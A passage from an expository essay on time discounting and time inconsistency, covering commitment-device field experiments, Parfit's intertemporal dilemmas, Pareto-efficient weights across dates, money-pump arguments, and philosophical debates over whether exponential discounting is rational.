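With $\mu = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, such agents on day 0 estimate the 6 at 3 and the 10 at 3.33 on average, so a small majority prefer to wait. On day 1 they see the 6 exactly and estimate the 10 at 5 on average, so most of them take the 6. An observer who knows the true rewards can predict this reversal, but the agents can't, because each agent's best forecast of tomorrow's estimate is today's estimate. Each agent also expects to be better informed tomorrow, so it would rather give up some reward to keep the choice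 open than to close it.

Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now would lose the driver 2 units of utility, and hitting the hole will lose 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and at this distance the noise in what the driver sees has nine times the variance of the potholes' true losses. Drivers will estimate the loss at 1.3 on average, stay on course and hit the hole. They don't lack self-control, and tying their hands to the wheel would not have helped them.

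### Who pays to be bound

In theory, reversals and the wish to bind can occur without each other, so it matters how often they occur together in practice. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered a locked savings account to 710 randomly selected clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw until they reached it, except in emergencies such as a death in the family. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. The account was opened by 202 clients (28 per cent). After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about 8 dollars) more among clients offered the account than in a control group.

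The clients had earlier answered hypothetical questions about sooner and later rewards. Some were more impatient about near dates than about distant ones, and Ashraf and colleagues list five possible reasons. Temptation and hyperbolic discounting would both lead to a wish for commitment. Feelings about particular calendar periods, greater uncertainty about distant events and careless answers would not. Women who showed this pattern of impatience were more likely to open the account, which favours temptation or hyperbolic discounting. But this evidence is limited. The clients answered the questions on a single date, so the answers measure only stationarity. The association among men was not significant, and Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, point out that for women it appeared with questions about money but not with questions about rice or ice cream. They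 also mention studies of savers who may want to keep money from a spouse or their wider social circle. A consistent saver could want a locked account for that reason, much as the borrower wanted to hand over the ring.

Carrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between an unconditional 80 dollars and 80 dollars paid only if they visited at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. Choosing the conditional payment can only lose them money, so it looks like a pure wish to bind their future actions. 64 per cent of members chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. But the researchers also offered 80 dollars for visiting *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took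 one for fewer.

Nobody can be using both contracts to control the same bias. Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand to mistakes in valuing unfamiliar contracts, including a general tendency to accept whatever is new. They also told some members how often each had visited and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. These members chose fewer contracts for extra visits, although one would expect better self-knowledge to increase the wish to bind.

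The same experiment has a better measure of that wish. Someone who expects to visit 8 times should value an extra 10 cents per visit at about 80 cents. If they value it more highly, they must also value the additional visits that the bonus will cause. By this measure, members on average valued one more visit by their future selves at $1.78. Many of them therefore wanted to change their future behaviour, but their choice of contract was a poor guide to who wanted this and how much.

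Actual reversals are no better a guide to who will want to commit. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014) let people order groceries for home delivery in advance and change the order later. Around half accepted an offer to commit to their advance choices, but those whose choices were more inconsistent were less likely to accept.

People who choose to be bound often underestimate how strong the bond has to be. Carrera and colleagues estimate that gym members count later benefits at 0.55 of their value but believe they will count them at 0.84. Suppose someone with these values plans a task for tomorrow that takes 10 units of effort and brings 11 units of benefit afterwards. They expect to count the benefit as 9.24, which is too little to make them do the task, so they agree to an immediate penalty of 1 for skipping it. Avoiding the penalty raises the expected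 value of doing the task to 10.24, which is more than the effort. But when tomorrow comes, they count the benefit as 6.05, so the total is only 7.05 and they skip the task despite the penalty. A penalty of 4 would have been enough to make them do it.

Something like this seems to happen outside the laboratory. In the field experiment behind *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let poor clients choose their own savings plan and the penalty for missing it. Of these clients, 55 per cent defaulted and lost money, and John suggests that the penalties were too low. In *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices* (2024), Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues studied 1,232 men at high risk of HIV in Zomba, Malawi. About half of the men wanted to stake 1.38 dollars, roughly half a day's income, on going for a free HIV test within two months. Among those who staked the money and had no other help,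 64 per cent lost it. An ordinary appointment with a telephone reminder and no penalty raised the testing rate by 16 percentage points, twice as much as the stake did, and it worked best for the men who had wanted the stake. These men apparently did want to control their later conduct, but most of them misjudged what would help them do so.

Some people make the opposite mistake and turn down a commitment that would help them. DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, report a trial with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. Under the usual contract, clients repay whenever they like within three months, and those who don't finish lose their gold and anything they have paid. On average, these clients put their chance of recovering the gold at 92 per cent, but 44 per cent of the loans ended in default. The trial assigned some clients to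 three monthly instalments, with a 2 per cent fee on late ones, and let others choose between the two contracts. Compulsory instalments cut defaults by 7.7 percentage points and borrowing costs by 19 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the clients with a choice chose instalments, though clients who would have declined them also saved money when they were compulsory. DiTraglia and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains the low take-up, but neither overconfidence nor a survey measure of present bias predicted who would choose the instalments.

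A person's wish to bind their future actions is therefore weak evidence that their weights are inconsistent, and the absence of that wish is weak evidence that they are consistent. This problem does not arise for an agent whose designer wrote down its weights, because whether it wants to bind its future actions can be calculated from those weights and its forecast. Whether the weights make the agent lose anything is still an open question.

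### One choice and three choices

In the single choice between 6 and 10, binding the agent to wait for the 10 is better by the weights of day 0 and worse by those of day 1. It is better again by the weights of day 2, because the 10 arrives that day and the 6 would already be in the past. A critic who says that the agent should wait is using the weights of days 0 and 2 rather than those of day 1. These weights conflict, but neither outcome is wasteful, since each is best by the weights of some date.

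This changes if the agent faces the choice on each of days 1, 2 and 3, each time with the 6 available at once and the 10 arriving a day later.

| By the weights of | Waiting every time | Taking the 6 every time |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 |
| Day 2 | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Day 3 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 |

Waiting every time is also better by the weights of day 0, by 15 to 9, and by those of day 4, when the last 10 arrives. It is therefore better by the weights of every date. Yet on each of the three days, whatever the agent does on the other two, taking the 6 is better by that day's weights than waiting, because 6 is more than 5. An agent that foresees all its choices perfectly but cannot bind itself will therefore take the 6 three times.

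Judged by its day 1 weights, the agent gains 1 by taking the 6 on day 1. It loses 2 by taking the 6 on day 2, because it gets something it counts as 3 instead of 5, and it loses another 2 on day 3, which leaves it 3 worse off overall. Each day's choice gains 1 by that day's weights but loses more than 1 by the weights of other days.

Here the wish to bind does reveal waste. If a device is available on day 1, the agent will want to take the 6 that day and bind itself to wait on days 2 and 3, a plan worth 16 by the weights of day 1. This plan, too, is better than taking the 6 every time by the weights of day 2 (10 against 9) and day 3 (15 against 6), so even a selfish use of the device leaves no date worse off.

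### Dilemmas between dates

Parfit calls cases like this intertemporal dilemmas and gives an example from his own life. At any moment he best achieves his aims by wasting no energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at every moment. A critic could use such cases against the present-aim theory, because people who always do what best fulfils their present aims achieve less by the theory's own standard.

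Parfit replies that the theory does not fail on its own terms. It concerns what a person has reason to do at each time, not success across dates, and a person who follows it does the best they can at each time. On day 1 the agent ends up with 12 instead of 15, but its choices on days 2 and 3 caused that loss, since its choice on day 1 gained it 1.

Parfit then turns the objection on the critic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by choosing the selfish act, whatever the other does, but if both choose it, both do worse than if both had been generous. If a theory must succeed across dates, someone who recommends looking after one's own long-term interest needs to explain why it need not also succeed across people. Parfit thinks that moral theories and the present-aim theory both challenge a theory of prudence, and that its answer to the former may undermine its answer to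 the latter.

Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, argues that self-defeat alone is no reason to reject a theory. A self-defeating theory can still be free of contradiction, guide action and provide a standard for criticising people. One of his cases, taken from Hedden, is a Russian nobleman who is a fervent left-winger at 20 and knows he will be a fervent right-winger by middle age. At 20 he can sign a contract sending 50,000 dollars of his future inheritance to the left, and at 60 he can give 50,000 to the right. At each age he prefers to make his own gift, whatever he does at the other age. But the two gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would rather give nothing than give to both sides. His dilemma has the same structure as that of the agent with the 6 and the 10, although his tastes change and that agent's do not.

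Parfit and Fullhart seem right that no single choice in the three-round example is a mistake, but this does not justify designing an agent to follow the rule that produces those choices. Parfit concedes that if a whole society were choosing a code of conduct to teach in schools, then by the self-interest theory people should vote against teaching that theory, since everyone does better under some version of morality. The designer of an agent is in a similar position, choosing one rule for all of the agent's dates. If the designer wants the agent to do well by the weights of each date, the rule in the three-round example should not be "do what is best by today's weights", because every date would do better under a rule of waiting.

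### Taking every Pareto improvement

Demski offers a second definition of myopia, based on losses like these. Under this definition, an agent is myopic if it refuses some Pareto improvements among dates, meaning changes of plan that are better by the weights of at least one date and worse by those of none. The definition covers some behaviour that no generalized objective can express, such as a forecaster passing up the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score. But Demski finds it unsatisfying because it describes only what the agent fails to do and leaves out what the agent is trying to do.

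This definition also fits poorly with the forecaster that values only its next score. If that forecaster gives up a point on Monday, it gains four on Tuesday, but Monday's weights count only the lost point. Spoiling Monday's forecast is therefore not a Pareto improvement, so the forecaster doesn't refuse one by staying honest. Such an agent can miss a Pareto improvement only when two of its options tie. Under this definition, the agent that takes the 6 three times is a clearer case of myopia than the forecaster, even though it looks much further ahead.

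Demski also states that an agent that takes every Pareto improvement must act as if it had a single set of weights. This can be proved for a finite number of decision dates if the agent may also choose between plans by lottery. With two dates, one can draw each plan as a point, with its value by the weights of day 0 measured across the page and its value by the weights of day 1 measured up it. Lotteries fill in the straight lines between points, so the points that the agent can reach form a region without dents. If a plan admits no Pareto improvement, no reachable point lies above it without lying to its left, or to its right without lying below it. The plan is therefore on the upper right edge, and some straight line touches the region there and has the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives two numbers, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, neither negative and not both zero, such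 that the plan maximises $\lambda_0 V_0 + \lambda_1 V_1$. With more dates, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart replaces the line, and the plan maximises

$$\sum_n \lambda_n V_n = \sum_n \lambda_n \sum_{i \ge n} f_n(i)\, r_i = \sum_i f(i)\, r_i, \qquad f(i) = \sum_{n \le i} \lambda_n f_n(i).$$

The weight $f(i)$ depends only on the reward date, so the agent has an ordinary objective. Conversely, any plan that maximises such a sum with every $\lambda_n$ above zero admits no Pareto improvement, because an improvement would raise the sum.

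Whether a plan is efficient can depend on whether lotteries are available. In the earlier choice between 10 on day 1 only, 10 on day 2 only and 4 on each day, no weights make the equal plan best. But for an agent that values only the next reward, neither unequal plan is a Pareto improvement on the equal one. A coin toss between the unequal plans is worth 5 by each day's weights, compared with 4 for the equal plan, so the equal plan is no longer efficient once lotteries are available.

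If an agent's selves at different dates could bargain and took every available gain, they would therefore turn their generalized objective into an ordinary one. Demski recognises this and concludes that an agent meant to stay short-sighted must not reason in a way that would lead it to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, its selves at different dates will start to cooperate with one another.

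### Whose weights win

The proof says that efficient plans follow some single set of weights, but it leaves the multipliers $\lambda_n$ open. In the single choice between 6 and 10, waiting gains 2 by the weights of day 0, loses 1 by the weights of day 1 and gains 10 by the weights of day 2. Waiting is therefore best whenever

$$2\lambda_0 + 10\lambda_2 \ge \lambda_1 ,$$

and otherwise the agent should take the 6. Both choices are efficient, so an agent that seeks only to avoid waste has no reason to prefer either.

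Setting all the multipliers equal, which may look fair, can give later rewards more weight than earlier ones. Take an exponential agent with $c = 1/2$, and give past rewards no weight. The reward of day 0 counts only on day 0, so $f(0) = 1$. The reward of day 1 counts one half on day 0 and in full on day 1, so $f(1) = 1.5$. Similarly, $f(2) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12 + 1 = 1.75$, and the weights continue to rise towards 2. On every date the agent counts tomorrow's reward half as much as today's, yet the combined weight on day 1's reward is 1.5 times the weight on day 0's. Under the combined weights, 5 on day 1 is worth more than 6 on day 0 (7.5 against 6), but the agent on day 0 would prefer the 6 (6 against 2.5).

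The effect arises because the agent gives weight to future rewards but none to past ones, so a later reward counts on more dates. Other multipliers can weaken the effect but can't reverse it. Since $f(i) = \tfrac12 f(i-1) + \lambda_i$ and $\lambda_i$ is never negative, the combined weights can never fall by more than half from one day to the next. The combined agent is therefore always at least as patient as the agent on any single date. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy used this kind of reasoning in "The Social Discount Rate" (2004) to argue that governments should be more patient than their citizens. The conclusion depends on giving past rewards no weight. With only days 0 and 1, if the agent on day 1 counted the previous day's reward at half, both rewards would have a combined weight of 1.5.

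Equal multipliers are also not completely neutral, because they depend on a choice of scale. Doubling all the weights of one decision date changes none of that date's choices, but it doubles that date's influence on the sum. One way to fix the scale is to give each date's immediate reward a weight of 1. Another is to make each date's remaining weights add up to the same total, which would produce different combined weights. The agent's behaviour on separate dates gives no reason to prefer one convention over the other.

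### Weights frozen at one date

An agent that binds its future actions in effect counts only its preferences at the date it does so, by setting the multiplier for every other date to zero. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, Demski (2012) suggests that a hyperbolic agent able to rewrite itself perfectly would fix its discount curve to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

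Suppose the agent has $k = 1$ and rewrites itself on day 0 so that it always uses that day's weights. On day 0 it counts tomorrow's reward at half of today's, on day 10 at 92 per cent and on day 100 at 99 per cent. The survivor with an unknown risk of death has the same relative weights, but it grows more patient because it learns about its risk, while the rewritten agent learns nothing and grows more patient only because more time has passed since day 0.

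If the agent had first been able to rewrite itself on day 10, it would have started the discount curve there. It would then take 6 on day 10 over 10 on day 11 (discounted values of 6 and 5), whereas the agent frozen on day 0 would wait ($\tfrac{6}{11} \approx 0.55$ against $\tfrac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$). The agent's conduct therefore depends for years on when a technology happened to become available, even though its discount function treats all decision dates alike. The quasi-hyperbolic agent has a milder version of the problem. It trades off rewards that are still in the future the same way on every date, so the date of binding matters only for the reward received on that day.

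Demski also describes the opposite solution, in which the agent stops trying to control its future conduct and accepts now the steep discounting it will have later. He connects this with advice to live in the present. He suspects that people can settle at almost any rate of discounting between these extremes, and that something other than the wish for consistency determines which rate they settle at.

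Freezing can also remove things that the agent values on every date. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person with two kinds of reward, such as career success and good food. The person discounts both exponentially, but the second much faster:

$$V_n = \sum_{i \ge n} \left(\gamma_l^{\,i-n}\, r^l_i + \gamma_s^{\,i-n}\, r^s_i\right), \qquad 0 < \gamma_s < \gamma_l \le 1 .$$

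Each day the person makes long-term plans around rewards such as career success, then abandons them when rewards such as good food are close at hand. With $\gamma_l = 0.9$ for career success and $\gamma_s = 0.5$ for food, freezing the weights today means that in ten days food will have 0.3 per cent of its present weight relative to career success. The person becomes consistent by losing almost all interest in food. Giving both kinds of reward the same discount rate makes food too prominent, with a much larger part in long-term plans than it ever had. Armstrong suggests that some people would prefer to keep roughly their present mixture of work and indulgence, and that one could look for new weights that reproduce it with less waste.

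The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Armstrong's essay, defended freezing as the correct answer by definition. If an agent has to design its successor now, the best successor by its present preferences is one that shares them. This explains why an agent would freeze its weights as soon as it could. It is much less useful as guidance for an outsider who wants to help the agent, because the same reasoning applied ten days later would lead to a different successor.

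## Exploitation, arbitrariness and the case for exponential discounting

The agent that takes the 6 three times harms itself without help from anyone. A trader who knew its weights could also profit from it, and many economists think this threat is why rational agents must discount exponentially. Callender thinks their argument has a gap, and he repairs the argument as well as he can before rejecting it.

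The gap concerns stationarity, the fifth of the axioms from which Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein derived exponential discounting in 1982. The other four only secure a well-defined measure of value. A person's preferences on one date can violate stationarity without later reversing, and nobody can exploit a person who sticks to their preferences. Stationarity also isn't compelling in itself. Callender imagines somebody who would rather eat fish, vegetables, fish on three successive days than vegetables, fish, vegetables. If a day of fish is added before both plans, this person may prefer the second, because they dislike having fish twice in a row.

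Callender therefore derives stationarity from premises that have more appeal:

1. Rational preferences don't leave an agent open to exploitation, so they are time consistent.
2. Rational preferences aren't arbitrary, so they are time invariant.
3. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.
4. Stationarity and the other four axioms imply exponential discounting.

Steps 3 and 4 are mathematics, which leaves the first two premises to argue about.

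### A pump for the agent with the 6 and the 10

Suppose the agent holds a claim to the 6 on day 1, and a trader holds a claim to the 10 on day 2. On day 0 the trader offers to swap the claims for a fee of 1, payable at once. The 6 counts as 3 that day and the 10 as 5, so a naive agent accepts. On day 1 the trader offers to swap back for 0.5. The 6 now counts as 6 and the 10 as 5, so the agent accepts again. It has the 6 it started with and has paid 1.5 in fees. The trader could have charged almost 2 for the first swap and almost 1 for the second. An exponential agent with $c = 0.9$ would also pay for the first swap, but would never pay to reverse it.

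A sophisticated agent foresees the second swap. It knows that if it pays 1 on day 0, it will end up with 5.5 on day 1. By its day-0 weights, paying is worth $2.75 - 1 = 1.75$ and doing nothing is worth 3, so it refuses. If the trader makes the first exchange final, paying 1 leads to the 10. That is worth $5 - 1 = 4$, so the agent accepts, but the trader has then sold it a binding device.

Foresight gives less protection if a trader will make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. Suppose the agent expects 20 on day 1 and 20 on day 2. On day 0 the trader offers it 7 more on day 2 in exchange for 6 less on day 1. On day 1 the trader offers it 5.5 more that day in exchange for 10 less on day 2.

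| Trades accepted | Day 1 | Day 2 | Value on day 0 | Value on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| First only | 14 | 27 | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| Second only | 25.5 | 10 | 17.75 | 30.5 |
| Both | 19.5 | 17 | 18.25 | 28 |

On day 1 the agent will accept the second offer whether or not it accepted the first. Knowing this on day 0, it compares 18.25 with 17.75 and accepts the first offer as well. It ends up with less on both days than if it had refused both offers. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, proves that a trader can construct such a pair of offers against any agent whose preferences are time invariant but not stationary, and that foreseeing the offers doesn't help. The agent could avoid the loss only if it had a way to bind itself.

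These pumps differ from the classic one, which works on cyclical preferences. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* defines an agent's preferences as cyclical if it strictly prefers each item in a sequence to the one before, and also prefers the first item to the last. Such an agent can pay for a series of trades that returns it to the item it started with, while its preferences stay the same. The agent with the 6 and the 10 does not have cyclical preferences on any date. The trader has to wait for its preferences to change, and needs a new pair of rewards once day 1 has passed.

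### What competition among traders prevents

The trader in these examples has no rivals. In the lecture notes *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) works out what rivals would change. A naive agent with $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 1$ has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days, and its daily utility is the logarithm of its consumption. A single trader offers it 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead. The agent finds this just as good and, Laibson assumes, accepts. The next day the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two amounts of 1.46, and the agent again finds the offer just as good. It ends up with 2.91, 1.84 and 0.92, less on every day than it had at the start. A sophisticated agent would keep its 3, 2 and 1.

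If several traders compete for the naive agent's business, they have to offer better terms. The agent then gets 3, 1.5 and 1.5 in the first trade, and in the second it exchanges the last two amounts for 2 and 1. After both trades, it has neither gained nor lost anything.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own (a Dutch book), however badly they misjudge their own future behaviour. The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that each date contributes to the total independently of the others, as in all the weighted sums considered here. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that also rules out Dutch books. Trading costs weaken the protection, but Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version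 of *Safety in Markets*, found that Dutch books are then plausible only for agents who misjudge their own future behaviour.

However, competition doesn't stop the agent from harming itself. Laibson gives a sophisticated agent 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and lets it trade at competitive prices, one unit for one unit. The agent knows on the first day that on the second it will divide whatever remains in the ratio 2 to 1. Its best response is to consume 3 units immediately, which leaves 2 for the second day and 1 for the third. The total is still 6, so nobody has exploited it. Yet by the weights of every date, the agent would have been better off with no market, consuming the original 2.5, 2 and 1.5.

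The agent would also have been better off signing a contract that fixed all three amounts. Laibson notes that such a contract works only if the agent sees the need for it and no third party helps the agent undo it. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) find that consumers who contract over many periods have smooth consumption in every period but the last. The last period matters less as the contract gets longer, so the loss from favouring the present shrinks towards zero.

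Exploitation is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of what is wrong with inconsistent discount weights. Whether a money pump succeeds depends on how many traders there are and what they may offer, and the losses between dates can occur even if no trader profits.

### Selling tomorrow's reward cheaply

An agent with little time preference can't money-pump a steep exponential discounter, contrary to Demski's passing remark about steep discounters in *Partial Agency*. Take an agent with $c = 1/2$ that will receive 10 tomorrow. It values the 10 at 5, so it will sell it for 6 today. A patient buyer with $c = 0.9$ values the 10 at 9, so it will pay 6. Both gain by their own weights, as borrowers and lenders usually do. A money pump would return the seller to where it started with less money, but this trade gives it something it wanted more than the 10.

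Repeating the trade can make it look more like a pump, even though the agent would have chosen the whole series of trades in advance. Suppose the agent has an income of 10 every day for ever, and each day sells the next day's 10 for 6. It consumes 16 on day 0 and 6 on every day after that, when it could have had 10 a day. The day-0 weights on all later days add up to 1, so on day 0 the series of trades is worth $16 + 6 = 22$ and keeping the income is worth $10 + 10 = 20$. The agent therefore prefers the series on day 0, and it isn't mistaken about where the trades will lead.

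The agent may regret the single sale tomorrow, depending on how it weighs the 6 it has already consumed. If the exponential formula is extended backwards, a reward one day in the past has the weight $(1/2)^{-1} = 2$, so the 6 counts as 12, which is more than 10, and the agent has no regret. If past rewards count for nothing, the agent compares 0 with 10 and wishes it hadn't sold.

Callender uses such regret to argue that exponential discounters also have preference reversals. His example is a person who spends a fortune in one wild weekend and regrets it on Monday. The weekend's pleasures are now in the past, so the person values them differently. *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (Callender, 2022) treats discounting the past and discounting the future as common attitudes.

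Applying the discount formula to the past gives strange results. Miller, Norton and Latham, in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, consider someone who halves the value of a dollar for each month of delay. Run backwards, the formula doubles a dollar's value for each month since it was received, so this person values 5 dollars received two months ago as much as 20 dollars now. Past pleasures likewise count for more the more distant they are.

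By the same rule, 80 dollars due in two months is worth 20 dollars now, so this person would be indifferent between 5 dollars two months ago and 80 dollars two months ahead. Miller and colleagues attach the 80 to the past and the 5 to the future, which reverses the formula, but either pairing looks odd. They report a survey in which the average participant preferred good events to be near the present, whether past or future. This average combined three sizeable groups, who preferred near events, preferred distant events or had no preference. Participants' attitudes to the future did not predict their attitudes to the past, and a few did combine the two as the formula prescribes.

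None of this makes the exponential agent time inconsistent. Time consistency concerns plans that the agent can still carry out, and by Monday morning it can no longer change the weekend. A trader can't profit from the regret by selling the 10 back for the 6 either, because the agent has already consumed the 6. The regret is unpleasant, but it changes nothing unless it influences the agent's later choices. Callender replies that attitudes to the past may influence a risk-averse person's choices about the future.

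### Whether being exploitable is irrational

Callender's main doubt about premise 1 is that the mere possibility of loss proves little. To exploit the agent with the 6 and the 10, a trader has to know that the agent will change its mind, when it will do so, and at what prices it will trade. Few people meet such traders, and a person may reasonably expect never to meet one.

The size of the possible loss matters too. Callender compares an exponential discounter, whose weights for today, tomorrow and the day after are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with someone whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. If the second person applies these weights afresh each day, they are inconsistent, but only when the later reward is between 2 and 2.08 times the earlier one. Given a choice between 10 on day 1 and 20.5 on day 2, they prefer the 10 on day 0 (5 against 4.92) and the 20.5 on day 1 (10.25 against 10). A trader could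 get at most 0.08 for the swap on day 0 and 0.25 for the swap on day 1. It would be strange if this person were irrational and the exponential discounter, whose weights are almost the same, were not.

Callender also draws on an older debate about beliefs. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. But avoiding all such bets requires being certain of every logical truth, including those nobody has proved, which seems too much to ask of a reasonable person. Someone with such beliefs will also accept some sets of bets that are sure to win, so one needs a reason to consider only the losses.

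A defender of the money-pump argument can answer that the trader is only a device for exposing a fault. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments, including against agents that look ahead. The answer is persuasive for the faults the book targets, such as cyclical preferences, because the agent would pay to end up where it started even if no trader came. It is less persuasive when the preferences belong to different dates. As Hanson's point about groups implies, a trader could take money in the same way from two people who disagree about the 6 and the 10, though neither has a fault. The pump shows that the two decisions conflict, which the agent's critic and defender already agree on.

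Callender's other objection is that people change. It sounds odd, not rational, when somebody explains that they bought a bright orange car because they wanted one ten years ago. Time consistency seems to demand that people keep preferences they have outgrown. One could restrict the demand to "ultimate" preferences, such as a preference for whichever ice cream one would most enjoy, which stays the same when one's favourite flavour changes from coffee to chocolate. Hedden considered and rejected a principle of this kind. Callender objects that such a principle is untestable, because one can always redescribe a change of preference as an unchanged preference at some deeper level.

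This objection matters more for people than for the agent with the 6 and the 10, whose tastes don't change. Callender concedes that people have some reason to be consistent over short periods in which little else happens, as when a person sets an alarm at night for the next morning. The agent's two decisions are only a night apart, so its case is about as favourable to premise 1 as any could be.

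### Neutrality about the present and about the calendar

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, argues for time consistency without relying on exploitation. Philosophers from Spinoza to Rawls have held that a rational person doesn't care when a good or harm occurs in their life, except where the timing affects its value. Callender points out that "when" can mean either whether an event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes, or its date, which doesn't.

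Each meaning gives a different kind of neutrality. Neutrality about where the present is implies time consistency, which means that preferences between rewards on fixed dates stay the same when the decision date changes. Neutrality about the calendar implies time invariance, which means that preferences stay the same when the decision date and the rewards all move by the same amount of time. Someone who is neutral in both ways therefore discounts exponentially, if at all.

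Neutrality about the calendar needs some qualification because of cases like Strotz's birthday champagne. A defender can ask whether the person would still care about the date if the birthday moved too. Callender finds this sort of reply unpromising and prefers to assign all concern for particular dates to the value of the reward, leaving only concern for nearness in the discount function, as Strotz did. Weights then depend only on delay by definition, and premise 2 no longer needs a moral argument. But this narrows the conclusion to the claim that any remaining discounting must be exponential to be consistent, which Strotz had already shown.

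An exponential discounter who prefers 6 today to 10 tomorrow can still count as neutral about time, because it doesn't need to know what day it is. To compare two rewards, it needs only their sizes, their order and the number of days between them. It gives no special weight to the present or to any particular date, but it does favour earlier rewards over later ones. Rawls also rejected this preference for earlier rewards, writing that "something's being earlier or later" is no reason to care about it more or less.

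### Why stop at exponential discounting?

Greene argues in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* that the thinkers Callender quotes in support of premise 2 all argue for no discounting at all. Greene says that using them to defend exponential discounting is like defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who regards taxation as theft.

The inference is valid, since an agent that never discounts is time invariant, but the argument proves too much. If nearness is an arbitrary reason for preferring a reward, then every weight should be equal, and stationarity follows without premise 1. But the discount rate is then zero, which rules out the exponential discounter with $c = 1/2$. If nearness is not arbitrary, it is hard to see why an agent must respond to it in the same way every day, given that different people may discount at different rates.

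Callender accepts that his derivation permits a discount rate of zero without requiring it, and he suggests a stricter principle for those who want to require it. But his formula for the principle compares two rewards due on the same date, so any discounter can satisfy it. To exclude discounting, the principle has to require indifference between receiving the same reward on two different dates.

Greene concludes that only two positions are stable. If we may criticise the content of people's preferences as well as their consistency, we should reject all discounting for nearness, because a person who discounts accepts a worse life by their own standards for an arbitrary reason. If we may criticise only consistency, we should allow both discounting and preference reversals, since preferences held at different times don't contradict each other. Greene thinks economists arrived at the exponential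 rule as a compromise, because they disliked discounting but had given up criticising the content of preferences, and so criticised as much discounting as they could by calling it inconsistent. He makes one exception to rejecting all discounting. An agent that lives forever might need a very slight preference for nearness to keep it from postponing a splurge forever, as the agent that doesn't discount does when offered 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on.

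The choice between these two positions may be less stark than Greene suggests. The losses between dates give a reason to want consistent weights that doesn't depend on whether nearness matters. But that reason is about efficiency and favours any set of weights that stays fixed, exponential or not.

### Whether anyone discounts for time alone

Callender objects to premise 2 on the grounds that the charge of arbitrariness applies only to "pure" time preferences, which concern only timing. He argues that real people have none, because waiting brings uncertainty, ageing and the approach of death. Rules for imaginary beings unaffected by these things would be of little use to us, because their preferences would be so unlike ours. Callender adds that nobody tries to isolate a pure preference about space. People prefer to live far from rubbish dumps and near footpaths because of smells, roads and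 scenery, and he thinks preferences about time are just as mixed.

Miller and colleagues go further, arguing that any creature that can make decisions also ages, because deliberation requires records of the past and the physical processes that leave records also cause aging. Its time preferences are therefore impure. They also found that small changes of method alter people's answers. When researchers asked people how far they agreed that they would rather eat their most disliked meal yesterday than tomorrow, most preferred yesterday. When people instead moved a slider between yesterday and tomorrow, most put the meal in the future, perhaps because moving the slider made them feel that they might still avoid the meal.

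Greene answers that a preference doesn't have to be pure to be arbitrary. Suppose somebody prefers a fish and chip shop because it is cheap and because it is more likely to give them food poisoning. The first reason is sensible, but it doesn't make the second one sensible, even if nobody ever chooses a shop for the second reason alone. Likewise, someone may want a cookie today partly because tomorrow's cookies are less certain and partly because today is sooner, and we can still ask whether the second reason should count.

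Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, written for the same journal discussion, defends a similar position. He argues that a person can also be arbitrary by giving a legitimate consideration too much weight, for example by overestimating how unpleasant it will be to wait a week for a doughnut. Smartt grants that outsiders may be unable to tell what lies behind a preference, but holds that the standard still applies. He compares the case to that of Maurice, a traveller who chooses Rome over mountaineering, home over Rome, and mountaineering over home. Maurice can escape the charge of circularity by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and so is a different option from just staying at home. Perhaps anyone with circular preferences could say something similar, but if the redescription is false, the preferences are circular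 whether or not anybody can prove it.

Greene and Smartt seem right that Callender's difficulty is mainly one of measurement. Because of it, economists can't show that a given person discounts for nearness alone. The difficulty doesn't arise for the agent with the 6 and the 10, whose time preference is pure by stipulation. Whether that preference is arbitrary then depends on whether reason can criticise desires at all, which is an older disagreement.

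### Caring less about a self that is less like you

One way to show that discounting isn't arbitrary is to find something other than time that weakens as the delay grows. Parfit suggested psychological connectedness: the memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits that link a person now to the same person later. Fewer of these links survive over longer periods, so it may be rational to care less about one's more distant future. Ahmed argues that the standard form of this justification supports only discounting that a trader can exploit.

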